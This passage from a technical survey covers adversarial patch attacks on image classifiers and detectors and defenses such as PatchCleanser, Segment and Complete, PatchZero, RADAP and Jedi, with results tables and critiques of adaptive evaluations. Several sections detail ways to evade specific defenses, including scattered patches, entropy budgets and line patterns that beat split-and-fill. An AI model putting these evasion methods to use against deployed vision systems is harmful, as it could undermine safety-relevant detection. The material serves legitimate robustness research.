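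Without the filter, an ordinary patch reduced the Faster R-CNN detector's mAP from 44.67% to 19.33%. With the filter, mAP was 44.33% against the ordinary patch and 38.00% against the split gray one. The filter therefore retained about 75% of its benefit:

$$\frac{38.00 - 19.33}{44.33 - 19.33} = \frac{18.67}{25.00} \approx 0.75$$

The patches harmed the detector mostly by making it report objects that weren't there. The filter did worse when measured by these false objects. The ordinary patch caused 7.2 per image without the filter and 0.89 with it. The split gray patch caused 3.3 with the filter, so the filter kept about 62% of its benefit.

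Even these figures may overstate how well the filter works. Feng and colleagues don't report how well the split gray patch works without the filter. A gray patch with a fixed white cross gives the attacker much less to optimize, so some of the 38.00% could be due to a weak patch rather than the filter.

A test with only the fine-detail rule, which let the attacker keep the patch's colors, supports this. With this filter, mAP was 33.67% against the ordinary patch and 31.33% against one with a white cross. When the attack could also choose a single color for the cross, mAP fell to 18.33%, slightly below the score with no defense. The cross can evidently defeat the fine-detail rule completely, but the attack is much weaker when the cross has to be white.

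The same attack did poorly against all three rules together, with an mAP of 43.33%. It handled the color rules crudely, forcing every pixel back to an allowed color after each step. Feng and colleagues suggest building the rules into the loss, or flattening small, well-chosen regions instead of a whole cross. They tried neither, and ran each attack for only 100 steps.

### Pieces that no single mask can cover

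PatchCleanser's proof requires at least one of its masks to cover the whole patch. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) targets this requirement by scattering the patch across the image.

The attack divides the image into squares of 7 by 7 pixels and includes or excludes each square as a whole. A 224-by-224 image has 1,024 of these squares, so a patch covering 3% of it uses about 30, some of which may touch. To choose the squares, the attack first gives every pixel a transparency between 0 and 1, which it can optimize by gradient, while a penalty pushes whole squares toward zero. It then keeps the squares with the most weight, fixes their positions, and optimizes the pixels inside them.

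A density penalty spreads the pieces out by measuring how much the number of patch pixels varies across 64 equal regions of the image. A structural penalty discourages pixels that differ from all their neighbors but allows edges, where a pixel resembles at least one neighbor. It also gives less weight to changes where the original image is already busy.

The most important step is image dropout, as He and colleagues call it. At each iteration, they make 128 copies of the patched image, black out a random square in each, and optimize the patch on all the copies together. The patch then has to fool the classifier even when PatchCleanser's masks cover any one part of it. The masked copies also have to agree on the same wrong label, or PatchCleanser will detect the attack. Partway through, the attack therefore finds the most common wrong label and targets it.

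The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. Each patch covers 3% of the image, and PatchCleanser is set to withstand a single patch of that size.

| Attack | No defense | PatchCleanser | Wrong label certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LaVAN* (one patch) | 6.2% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| Scattered stickers | 0.0% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
| DorPatch without image dropout | 4.7% | 86.7% | 0.0% |
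| DorPatch without density penalty | 4.7% | 9.0% | 47.5% |
| DorPatch | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |

PatchCleanser raised accuracy by 83 points against LaVAN but by only 6 against DorPatch. Scattering alone can't explain the difference, because the sticker attack also uses separate pieces and PatchCleanser still recovered more than half of the labels. DorPatch hardly worked without image dropout, while removing the density penalty made little difference to accuracy. An attack that has to work after losing any one region probably spreads out even without that penalty.

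These results do not contradict the proof. If none of the masks covers the patch, every first-round prediction can be the same wrong label, and the defense returns that label.

The last column shows how often a wrong label passed PatchCleanser's certification check, which requires the label to stay the same under every pair of masks. If a patched image passes, adding another small patch would not change its label, but that label may already be wrong. When DorPatch covered 6% of the image and PatchCleanser was still set for 3%, wrong labels passed the check for 80.9% of images. By comparison, Xiang and colleagues had certified the correct label for 50.0% of clean ImageNet images at the 3% setting with the same type of network.

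The design of He and colleagues' attack clearly relies on knowing how PatchCleanser works, although they describe their attacker as knowing nothing about the defense. The attack doesn't use PatchCleanser's settings or code. They black out one square in each copy of the image to make PatchCleanser return a wrong label, and two to get that label certified.

Using more masks at once helps only a little. With two masks in a single round, accuracy against the 3% patch rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Enough masks to cover about 30 scattered pieces would hide most of the picture.

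DorPatch also weakened two defenses that look for suspicious pixels. With a 3% patch and a different classifier, Local Gradients Smoothing raised accuracy from 7.4% to 99.8% against *LaVAN*, but only from 3.1% to 35.9% against DorPatch, about 35% of the gain it achieved against LaVAN. Digital watermarking kept about 18% of its gain, reaching 19.6% accuracy against DorPatch. The attack's loss included neither defense. Splitting the patch was again not enough by itself. Without the structural penalty, Local Gradients Smoothing restored accuracy to 75.5%, even though the pieces were much smaller than the blocks it averages over. The DorPatch experiments did not include a trained segmenter, so they don't show whether one would find the pieces.

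### What splitting costs

Splitting a patch can reduce the total area an attack needs, but the attack still depends on area. *Area is all you need* (2023) found that a patch optimized for small sizes was weaker than a standard one at every size, and concluded that total area matters more than optimizing for size. DorPatch also depends on area. Accuracy with PatchCleanser was 10.2% when DorPatch's pieces covered 3% of the image and 1.2% when they covered 6%.

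Attacks on object detectors may also have less room to scatter patches. *DetectorGuard* (2021) argues that several patches do the most damage when they are close to the object they're meant to hide, and therefore to one another. A defender could then treat them as one larger patch. LDAP's results don't conflict with this, since its patches have to influence the detection of a single person or car. But a mask large enough to cover all the pieces could also hide much of the object.

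The search takes more computation as well. LDAP needed about six minutes per image on one graphics card. Using five rectangles instead of ten saved only a few seconds and raised the area needed on Faster R-CNN from 9.4% to 15.8%, while using fifteen reduced the area almost no further. DorPatch runs up to 5,000 steps in each of its two stages, with 128 masked copies per step, or up to 1.28 million copies per image. The resulting patches are closely fitted to one classifier. When He and colleagues tried patches covering 6% of the image on a second classifier, only 45.3% still worked.

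LDAP patches are harder to print than DorPatch patches. Their pieces have partly transparent edges and add to the pixels underneath, while an ordinary sticker replaces those pixels. To print a piece, an attacker would have to know exactly how the surface looks to the camera and reproduce that in the sticker. Zhu and colleagues tested only digital images.

He and colleagues did print DorPatch. They glued photographs of two street signs to a wall, cut out the pieces of a patch covering 12% of the image, and stuck them on the photographs. Setup took about 30 minutes, mostly for cutting, compared with 5 for a single patch. In 1,000 video frames taken under different lighting and at angles of up to 30 degrees, the classifier was never right without a defense, and PatchCleanser raised its accuracy to at most 2.4%. Against a single patch made with a GAN, PatchCleanser raised accuracy from 16.0%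 to as much as 91.4%.

The camera was only 0.4 or 0.7 meters away, and He and colleagues cropped each frame to suit the distance, so the pieces stayed about the same size in the classifier's input. Small pieces could be much less effective from farther away. If a sign 60 centimeters wide fills a 224-pixel image, a 7-pixel piece is about 2 centimeters wide. At four times the distance, without cropping, that piece spans less than 2 pixels and loses most of its detail. The repeated pattern in *Area is all you need* had a similar weakness. It survived image compression but not resizing.

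## Trained segmenters tested by their own authors

Defenses with a trained segmenter have some of the best published scores under adaptive attack, but most of these scores come from tests that the designers ran themselves. Designers know their own defense better than anyone else but have little to gain from breaking it, so the strength of each attack matters as much as the score.

### Segment and Complete under adaptive attack

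Liu and colleagues tested Segment and Complete with a Faster R-CNN detector on 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from xView, a collection of overhead photographs. They put one square patch at a random place in each image and optimized it for that image in 200 steps. They ran each test three times with new patch locations and averaged the scores.

Patches of 100 by 100 pixels cut the undefended detector's mAP on COCO from 49.0% to 14.4%. With the defense running, mAP was 45.0% against the non-adaptive attack and 44.0% against the adaptive one. The defense therefore retained about 97% of its benefit:

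$$\frac{44.0 - 14.4}{45.0 - 14.4} = \frac{29.6}{30.6} \approx 0.97$$

The table compares it with three filters that need no training. All scores are mAP on COCO with 100-pixel patches.

| Defense | No patch | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | – |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 16% |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 13% |
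| Local Gradients Smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 7% |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 97% |

Liu and colleagues attacked the filters by assuming on the backward pass that each one returns its input unchanged. This crude approximation still removed nearly all the benefit of Local Gradients Smoothing, much as Chiang and colleagues had found for classifiers. Segment and Complete retained between 92% and 97% at all three patch sizes on both datasets.

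Segment and Complete was harder to attack because it makes a series of yes-or-no decisions about which pixels exceed the detection threshold, which candidate squares match the marked pixels closely enough, and whether any matching square covers a given pixel. The attack uses the straight-through estimator at each decision.

To decide whether to mask a pixel, the algorithm counts the matching squares that cover it. The straight-through estimator passes the gradient to every square that could cover the pixel, including those that don't match. Liu and colleagues worried that this would send the gradient to the wrong places, so they tried a smooth formula whose gradient goes almost entirely to the matching squares. On 200 xView images, with the defense's final settings, the attack using this formula was weaker, leaving mAP 1.1 to 2.7 points higher than the straight-through attack did. They think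 this is because the formula only approximates the real defense.

They tuned shape completion more than they tuned the attacks on it. They tried three forms of attack, but 48 combinations of shape completion's settings, which they tested on the same 200 images under the attack they judged strongest. With 100-pixel patches, mAP ranged from 12.1% to 17.9% across these combinations, and the settings they chose gave 17.5%.

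### Where the robustness comes from

Liu and colleagues trained the segmenter in two steps. They first showed it 50,000 COCO images with patches made against the detector. In the second step, which they call self-adversarial training, they attacked the segmenter itself. For each training image, they optimized a patch to make the segmenter's mask as wrong as possible, then adjusted the segmenter's weights $\theta$ to correct the mask:

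$$\min_\theta \; \lambda\, \ell(S_\theta(x), 0) + (1 - \lambda) \max_P \; \ell(S_\theta(A(x, l, P)), M)$$

Here $S_\theta(x)$ is the segmenter's probability map, $M$ is the true patch mask, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between the two. The formula leaves out the averaging over images and locations. The first term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.3$, keeps the segmenter from marking clean images.

This formula doesn't include the object detector, so training is faster and the same segmenter can protect a different detector. With the SSD detector and 100-pixel patches, the segmenter raised mAP from 10.4% to 38.5% under an attack that adds momentum to the usual gradient steps.

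The next table shows what each component contributes, with an adaptive attack on each version and 100-pixel patches.

| Version | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter alone | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| With self-adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion as well | 44.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO, self-adversarial training accounts for 21.8 of the 29.6 points gained, and the segmenter alone adds only 4.3. An attacker with a copy of a segmenter trained only on ordinary patches can therefore get around most of its protection. On xView, shape completion contributes the most, 6.7 of the 16.8 points gained.

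Shape completion depends on assumptions about the attacker. Every patch in the main test was a square of a size that shape completion looks for. Liu and colleagues also tested rectangles, circles, ellipses, diamonds and triangles, all single, compact regions with about the same number of pixels. For these shapes, they added the segmenter's own mask to the completed one. They report strong robustness, although the completed masks could be larger than the patches.

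Another problem with the training formula is that its optimum is a harmless patch, one that copies the pixels it covers and so leaves the segmenter nothing to find. Training on many such patches would teach the segmenter to mark ordinary scenery. The defense left clean mAP unchanged at 49.0%, so the training attack probably stayed far from this optimum and produced mostly conspicuous patches. If so, the segmenter rarely trained on patches that are faint but still harmful.

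### Faint patches and printed patches

Liu and colleagues tested faint patches on xView by limiting how much the attack could change each pixel. They used the segmenter they had trained on patches without this limit. The defense weakened as the limit tightened and the patches became imperceptible, but it still did considerably better than no defense. They suggest training the segmenter with lower limits to improve the defense against such patches.

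The faint-patch attack was less thorough than the main one. Each of its 200 steps was 1/200 of the limit on pixel changes, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. In the main test, the steps added up to twice the limit. The invisible patches in *IAP*, which have no fixed limit on pixel changes, evaded the same defense every time.

For printed patches, Liu and colleagues used APRICOT, a collection of photographs of 60 such patches in real scenes. They trained a segmenter on photographs of 54 patches and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six. The detector reported the attacker's target object in 7.97% of the test photographs without the defense and 2.17% with it, or 11 photographs and three. The patches had targeted other detection models, and nobody had optimized them to evade this defense. The test therefore shows that a segmenter can find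 patches in real photographs, but not that it can resist an attacker who prints an adaptive patch.

Failures also occurred after the segmenter had found the patch. On COCO, the detector sometimes misclassified the black square left after the patch was removed as a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. Liu and colleagues suggest training the detector on images with random black blocks, but the defense would then lose the advantage of not modifying the task model.

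### PatchZero's two-stage training

*PatchZero*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, fills the masked pixels with the dataset's average color. It doesn't use shape completion and only widens the mask by a few pixels, so its robustness depends almost entirely on the segmenter.

The adaptive attack is end to end and uses BPDA, with a smooth sigmoid as the substitute for the hard threshold. Xu and colleagues use this attack in both training and testing. An untrained segmenter gives nearly random gradients, which would misdirect the attack, so they start training with patches made against the task model alone. Once the segmenter can locate those, they switch to adaptive patches and make new ones against its current weights at every training step.

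They expected that the attacker might always win by moving last, but training stabilized and the segmenter learned to find the adaptive patches. The table shows accuracy for the two classification datasets and AP for PASCAL VOC. RESISC-45 contains overhead images. AutoPGD is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Dataset and attack | No defense | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | Share retained |
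|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD | 14.35 | 75.60 | 55.46 | 67% |
| ImageNet, AutoPGD | 9.40 | 76.80 | 70.02 | 90% |
| RESISC-45, PGD | 3.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 93% |
| RESISC-45, AutoPGD | 1.7 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 90% |
| PASCAL VOC, PGD | 6.5 | 41.5 | 35.1 | 82% |

On ImageNet, AutoPGD did more damage than PGD without a defense, but against the defense, adaptive PGD did much more damage than adaptive AutoPGD. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues let PGD change pixels over the full brightness range but limited AutoPGD to 30% of it. An attacker can choose the stronger method, so the 67% result is the better guide for ImageNet.

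Even 67% may slightly overstate the share retained, because the non-adaptive scores in the table come from segmenters that had also trained on adaptive patches. In another experiment, a segmenter trained only on ordinary PGD patches reached 81.07% against such patches, about five points higher. With that score as the baseline, the share retained falls to 62%.

Xu and colleagues do not report how a segmenter with only the first stage of training performs under adaptive attack, so their results can't show how much the second stage helps. Segment and Complete, by contrast, includes an ablation that shows how much self-adversarial training helps.

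### A one-point gap in the mask

Xu and colleagues also measured how well the segmenter's masks matched the patches on RESISC-45. The masks covered 99.8% of patch pixels under the non-adaptive AutoPGD attack and 98.8% under the adaptive attack. In both cases, 99.1% of masked pixels belonged to a patch. By these measures the adaptive attack hardly affected the segmenter, yet classification accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%.

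Most of this 8.6-point drop in accuracy must come from patches that the mask covered almost entirely. The patches were all the same size, so if the attack had hidden some completely and left the rest alone, a one-point loss of coverage would mean about one missed patch in a hundred images, and accuracy would fall by only about one point. On average, the mask left about 70 of a patch's 5,900 pixels uncovered. Xu and colleagues say these exposed pixels tend to lie along the patch's border.

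Mask accuracy can therefore stay close to perfect while an adaptive attack succeeds. This may also explain why completing the mask helped Segment and Complete so much on xView, since filling in a missing strip of the mask removes the pixels that this kind of attack relies on.

### Subtle patches and PatchZero

One of the three attacks Xu and colleagues used made less conspicuous patches, though they did not set out to test faint ones. It adapts a method by Carlini and Wagner designed to keep changes small. Without a defense, it left ImageNet accuracy at 49.57%, so it was much weaker than the other two attacks.

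The subtler patches were harder to find than AutoPGD patches. A segmenter trained on AutoPGD patches restored accuracy to 81.13% against AutoPGD, almost as high as a perfect mask would have. Against the subtler patches, it restored accuracy to only 66.97%, while a perfect mask would have restored it to 81.37%. That is a gain of 17.4 points, or 55% of the 31.8 points a perfect mask would have gained.

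Training a segmenter on the subtle patches helped it against both subtle and obvious ones. It reached 77.41% against the subtle patches and more than 80% against PGD and AutoPGD. Xu and colleagues conclude that learning to find subtle patches also teaches a segmenter to find obvious ones. But adding subtle patches to a training set of obvious ones may not be enough. The first version of *PatchZero* included a segmenter trained on all three kinds together, which scored above 80% against PGD and AutoPGD but only 71.01% against the subtle patches.

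All of these results come from non-adaptive attacks. The ImageNet results include no adaptive score for the subtle attack, so the kind of patch the segmenter handled worst was never optimized to evade it.

The published failures include a patch that the segmenter missed because its texture resembled the background. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) shows a similar failure in a driving simulator. It retrained the segmenters of PatchZero and Segment and Complete on noisy patches covering a quarter of a vehicle's bounding box. Both removed noisy patches cleanly but missed a camouflage pattern that matched the surroundings. These are single examples without a success rate, but they fit the results for subtle patches.

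### RADAP and the split-and-fill step

*RADAP* protects face recognition, where an attacker might wear the patch as eyeglass frames or a face mask. It trains the segmenter on patches with random, irregular outlines, and the recognition model on partly covered faces so that it can still recognize a face after the patch is removed. The main test used 112-by-112-pixel photographs of 100 people.

The white-box attack again uses a sigmoid in place of the threshold on the backward pass. It was very effective against the segmenter alone, so the researchers added a step called split and fill, which divides the mask into an 8-by-8 grid of cells, each 14 by 14 pixels. If the segmenter has marked more than 14 of a cell's 196 pixels, the defense masks the whole cell; otherwise, it clears the cell. The table shows recognition accuracy with and without this step.

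| Patch shape | No defense | Segmenter alone: non-adaptive | Adaptive | With split and fill: non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames | 0.00 | 91.39 | 16.45 | 84.72 | 82.85 |
| Sticker | 0.32 | 92.55 | 71.90 | 91.28 | 91.15 |
| Face mask | 0.00 | 87.46 | 4.61 | 83.55 | 81.81 |
| Random rectangles | 17.22 | 92.11 | 61.38 | 89.97 | 89.76 |
| Random irregular shapes | 6.40 | 78.86 | 26.40 | 69.79 | 69.75 |

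The segmenter alone retained 78% of its benefit for the sticker, 18% for the eyeglass frames and 5% for the face mask. Adding split and fill raised this to at least 98% for every shape, but lowered accuracy against ordinary patches by one to nine percentage points.

Part of this improvement makes sense because an attacker now has to push at least 182 of a patch-filled cell's 196 pixels below the detection threshold to keep the cell in the image. An attack that only leaves holes in the mask no longer works, since a few detected pixels are enough to remove the whole cell.

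But the rule that helps remove large patches when the segmenter marks only part of them also discards correct marks on small, scattered pieces. A patch could consist of eight vertical lines, each one pixel wide and as tall as the image, with one line in each column of the grid. The lines would cover 896 pixels, or 7% of the image, with exactly 14 patch pixels in every cell. If the segmenter marked exactly those pixels, split and fill would clear the marks from every cell and leave the whole patch in place. A segmenter that also marked a few neighboring pixels would trigger removal. This example is calculated from the published algorithm, and such thin lines might not fool the recognition model.

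The near-perfect retention could be the result of a stalled attack. Split and fill adds a second hard threshold, the count of 14 pixels, after the segmenter's own. *RADAP* describes a smooth substitute only for the first. Without a useful gradient through the second, the attack would stall even if an evading patch existed. The researchers say that the segmenter alone suffers from obfuscated gradients and that split and fill reduces the problem. In Athalye and colleagues' sense of the term, the reverse seems more likely, since the attack on the segmenter alone worked and another hard threshold makes gradients harder to use. Running the patches that beat the segmenter alone through split and fill would be a simple check.

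The same experiments give another reason for doubt. Against random irregular shapes, Segment and Complete's accuracy was 21.83% under the non-adaptive attack and 26.29% under the adaptive one. The undefended model scored 5.71%, so the defense kept 128% of its gain in accuracy under the adaptive attack, which suggests that this attack was too weak. *RADAP* tests its own defense with the same kind of attack.

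Segment and Complete's accuracy in this comparison also depended heavily on the patch's shape. Against eyeglass frames, its accuracy was 30.76% under the non-adaptive attack and 14.42% under the adaptive one. Against the sticker, it was 90.66% and 88.88%.

### How thorough the attacks were

All three teams attacked the pipeline end to end. None reports an objective with a separate term for the segmenter's score, so there was no weight to tune. The main settings were as follows, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

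| Test | Steps | Step size | Largest change | Substitute for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 200 | 0.01 | 1.0 | Identity |
| PatchZero, ImageNet, PGD | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | Sigmoid |
| PatchZero, PASCAL VOC | 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Sigmoid |
| *RADAP* | 100 | 0.007 | 0.3 | Sigmoid |

These searches are short compared with DorPatch's, which ran for up to 10,000 steps. The limit of 0.3 in the last two rows also helps the defender, since someone who prints a patch can choose any color. Even with that limit, the patches aren't faint enough to test whether faint patches evade detection.

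None of the teams reports a number of restarts. With restarts, the attacker optimizes several patches for the same image from different starting points and keeps the best. Liu and colleagues did three runs, but they used new patch locations and averaged the results. Restarts would be especially useful here because an end-to-end attack can stall when it begins with a fully masked patch.

Xu and colleagues believe their sigmoid gives a stronger attack than the identity function Liu and colleagues used, but they couldn't compare the two because the code for Segment and Complete wasn't available. The difference may be small. *RADAP*'s printed formula applies the sigmoid to the segmenter's probability, and between 0 and 1 the sigmoid's slope only falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, while the identity's slope is always 1. The sigmoid therefore shrinks the gradient through the mask to between a fifth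 and a quarter of its size but barely changes its direction. The smaller gradient would matter mainly for pixels that are still exposed and also affect the mask, because their direct effect on the task model would then count for more relative to their effect through the mask.

Liu and colleagues could easily have tested a joint attack by adding two losses they already had, one from self-adversarial training, which optimized patches to fool the segmenter, and one from their ordinary attack, which optimized patches to fool the detector. The combined loss would have given a direct signal for hiding the patch even when the mask covered all of it. This attack wouldn't necessarily be stronger than the end-to-end attack, since a badly chosen weight between the losses can ruin it, but it would fail for different reasons.

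Xu and colleagues describe their adaptive patches as more colorful and granular than ordinary patches for classifiers, and more structured for object detectors. Liu and colleagues saw structured noise in the patches that attacked shape completion. In both cases the optimizer produced a different conspicuous pattern instead of fading the patch or matching it to the background. Adversarial training then taught PatchZero's segmenter to recognize the new patterns. High retention in these tests may therefore mean that the segmenter had learned the patterns this optimizer tends to find, while other patches could still evade it.

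No team optimized the position of separate patch pieces. *RADAP* came closest by using random rectangles, but the attack could change only their contents. Zheng and colleagues later judged Segment and Complete easy to bypass with an adaptive attack, which contradicts the 97% its designers reported from their own test.

Designers can respond to each new kind of patch by adding it to the training data. In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues accept that defenses such as Segment and Complete could resist irregular patches after retraining on enough examples, but they object to the burden of retraining whenever attacks change. Liu and colleagues' self-adversarial training for Segment and Complete took about eight hours on COCO with ten graphics cards. Wang and colleagues instead look for disturbances in entropy, texture and edges, which requires no training on patches.

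## Localizers built on a fixed image statistic

Unlike designers of segmenters, designers of localizers that measure a fixed statistic can argue that evading the localizer weakens the attack. If a patch depends on the measured property to work, an attacker who suppresses that property enough to keep the patch from being removed leaves it able to do little harm.

Jedi, by Tarchoun and colleagues, uses entropy to locate patches. They reason that a universal patch must pack more information into a small area than a natural image would, because it has to override many different scenes from within that area. They present this as an intuition supported by their experiments, and say that proving it would take further analysis.

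### What the argument requires

Write $s(P)$ for the statistic's value on a patch and $e(P)$ for the patch's success rate against the undefended task model. The lowest score possible for a patch with a success rate of at least $r$ is

$$m(r) = \min_{P\,:\,e(P) \geq r} s(P)$$

If the detection threshold is below $m(r)$, the localizer flags every patch with a success rate of at least $r$. The threshold must also be above the scores of most natural scenes, or the defense will erase them too. Suppose natural windows rarely exceed 6 bits of entropy. If every patch that works at least half the time has at least 6.5 bits, a threshold of 6.2 flags all of those patches and few natural windows. If one such patch has only 5 bits, the defender must either miss it or erase much of the scene.

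Each working patch found in an attack experiment proves that $m(r)$ is no higher than that patch's score, but a failed search does not set a lower limit. $m(r)$ should fall when the attacker can use a larger patch or has to fool the model on one image instead of many.

Research on naturalistic patches gives the argument some support. Yan, Zou and colleagues re-examined existing methods and found that naturalness constraints narrow the attacker's search and limit the strength of the attack. They also propose a new diffusion method to ease this problem, so they evidently think better search can recover some of the lost strength. The nearly invisible patches in *IAP* may be a counterexample, since they lost almost no strength at a large size. But looking natural to people is a different constraint from having low entropy, so each statistic has to be tested separately.

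### How Jedi finds and removes a patch

Jedi's statistic is the Shannon entropy of a window's brightness levels, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Take a 4-by-4 window with eight pixels at level 20, four at 90, two at 160 and two at 230. The shares $p_i$ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

Sixteen different levels would give 4 bits, the most that 16 pixels allow.

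Jedi slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position in a heat map. Tarchoun and colleagues found that no single threshold suited every image, so they set it by

$$\tau = \mu + (w_{tol} + w_{img})\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images from the same setting. The weight $w_{tol}$ reflects how much risk the defender accepts, and $w_{img}$ adapts the threshold to the entropy of the current image. With $\mu = 5$, $\sigma = 0.8$ and weights that add up to 1, the threshold is 5.8 bits. If a busy street raised the sum of the weights to 1.5, the threshold would be 6.2, and a patch of 6 bits would stay in the image.

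The regions above the threshold rarely match the patch exactly. Jedi first drops scattered clusters, which usually come from natural edges. It then passes the rest to an autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, which fills out the shape of the mask. The network learned to do this from masks with likely patch positions, sizes and shapes, so Jedi relies on some assumptions about the attack. Finally, Jedi repaints the masked area from the boundary inward, setting each pixel to a weighted sum of nearby pixels outside the hole.

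The table shows the results against ordinary patches, as accuracy for the first two datasets and AP for the others. The last column is the share of the lost score that Jedi recovered.

| Dataset | No patch | Patch, no defense | Patch, Jedi | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.10 | 39.26 | 64.34 | 72% |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 72.17 | 26.94 | 66.40 | 87% |
| CASIA (indoor) | 91.47 | 39.60 | 88.21 | 94% |
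| INRIA (outdoor) | 53.22 | 12.17 | 28.03 | 39% |

Jedi did far worse on INRIA, whose outdoor scenes also have high entropy. This is probably because the entropy of the patches overlapped with that of the scenery, so no threshold separated the two well, even before an attacker adapted.

### Giving the patch an entropy budget

To test their argument, Tarchoun and colleagues wrote an attack that keeps the patch's entropy below a fixed budget. Entropy is computed from the number of pixels at each level and has no useful gradient, so they made it a constraint instead of adding it to the loss. The attack optimizes the patch but stops at regular intervals to check its entropy. If the entropy is over budget, the attack picks some colors at random, tries replacing each with the most similar color already in the patch, and keeps the version that fools the model most often. It repeats this until the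 patch meets the budget, then resumes the optimization.

They ran the attack on Pascal VOC classification with no entropy limit and with entropy budgets of 7 and 5 bits. Without a limit, the patch succeeded 64% of the time. The low-entropy patch partly evaded Jedi but succeeded only 8% of the time. Raising the budget made the patch stronger but easier for Jedi to detect. They conclude that a patch Jedi can't detect is useless to an attacker.

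The result depends on how good the search was, and merging colors is a crude way to lower entropy. A budget of 5 bits still allows 32 equally common levels, which an attacker could spread from black to white and arrange in any order. The attack does not optimize this arrangement. An attacker could do so after fixing the palette, or could replace the count with a smooth approximation that has a gradient, as Bryniarski and colleagues did for the steganalysis detector.

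The budget is also stricter than evasion requires, because it applies to the whole patch while Jedi measures windows. If each quarter of a patch uses its own 32 levels equally often, the whole patch has 128 levels and an entropy of 7 bits, but a window inside any one quarter has an entropy of only 5 bits. Windows that overlap more than one quarter would have higher entropy, so this design would work best with large areas and gradual transitions.

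The communication argument itself has a gap, because the entropy Jedi measures depends only on how many pixels have each level, not on where they are. Any window with equal numbers of black and white pixels has an entropy of 1 bit, whether it is split into two solid halves or arranged as a fine checkerboard. A 50-by-50 patch has an enormous number of such arrangements, so low entropy doesn't prevent it from carrying a lot of information.

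Tarchoun and colleagues also tested Jedi against Hu and colleagues' GAN patches, which they had expected to have low entropy. Jedi recovered up to 76% of the affected predictions, and they take this as a sign that even natural-looking patches need high entropy. However, their localization scores make it less clear that Jedi was locating the patches. For naturalistic patches on INRIA, Jedi scored 38.80%, compared with 73.11% for Local Gradients Smoothing.

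When Wang and colleagues tested Jedi on the same kind of GAN patch, its mask had an IoU above 0.5 with the patch in only 8.45% of cases, but Jedi still raised the mAP of YOLOv3 from 22.52% to 54.21%. Evidently a poor mask can still disable a patch, which is consistent with what Zheng and colleagues found for NutNet.

### Why gradient smoothing is easier to evade

Local Gradients Smoothing looks for sharp changes between neighboring pixels, and a patch can have strong contrast without them. A ramp from black to white across 50 pixels changes by only about 5 of 255 levels per pixel. An attacker can lower such changes directly with the total variation penalty, which Wang and colleagues write as

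$$L_{tv} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(P_{i+1,j} - P_{i,j})^2 + (P_{i,j+1} - P_{i,j})^2}$$

With black as 0 and white as 1, a 50-by-50 checkerboard has a total variation of about 3,400, while a patch with one black half and one white half has about 50, although both have the same entropy. Unlike entropy, total variation has a gradient almost everywhere, so the attacker can add it directly to the loss.

The standard loss for hiding people already includes this smoothness penalty, to help the patch survive printing. Patches made with that loss hide people very well, so a patch can be smoothed at least somewhat and still work. Wang and colleagues tested defenses against such a patch on five detectors, and Local Gradients Smoothing restored less mAP than Jedi on all five. It still recovered part of the lost mAP, probably because the penalty was weighted for printing rather than evasion.

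Adaptive tests by Chiang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who targets the defense can do better. Evading the filter did not weaken the attack much in either test, so the sharp pixel changes that the basic attack produces seem mostly unnecessary.

### A signature and a contradiction

*We Can Always Catch You* compares a cue that depends on a particular attack with one that does not. The first cue is how much individual pixels influence the "person" score, which Liang and colleagues call a signature of existing patches. The method using this cue exposed 46 of 50 people hidden by ordinary patches, but 28 of 50 patches optimized to weaken the signature evaded the method. If all the new patches hid the person without a defense, the method caught 22 people instead of 46, or about 48% as many.

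Their second method looks for a contradiction in the detector's own output. A patch that hides a person from the detector in the full image may not hide them in a smaller part of it, so the method looks for objects that appear locally but disappear globally. It caught 47 of the 50 new patches. This doesn't show that it can withstand an adaptive attack, because the researchers had optimized those patches only against the first method. (The counts are from the 2021 version of the paper, which Liang and colleagues followed with a journal version in 2025.)

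An attacker could try to evade the second method by optimizing the patch on many partial views as well as the whole image, much as DorPatch optimizes on images with random squares blacked out. This is probably harder than removing a signature, which was only a side effect of how the attack worked. Some views might show the person's head or legs without the patch, and a patch on the chest can't change what the detector finds in those views. If the detector finds the person there, hiding the person in the whole image creates a contradiction.

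### PAD's two contrasts

PAD also tries to detect traits expected of any patch. Jing and colleagues reason that because a patch comes from a different source than the scene, its content should be unrelated to its surroundings and its image quality may differ from theirs.

For content, PAD compares each window with its four neighbors by mutual information,

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

which is how much knowing window $B$ reduces the uncertainty about window $A$. In a four-pixel example, let $A$ have brightness levels (0, 0, 255, 255). If $B$ is (10, 10, 200, 200), each pixel in $B$ tells you the matching pixel in $A$, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If $B$ is (10, 200, 10, 200), it tells you nothing, and the mutual information is zero.

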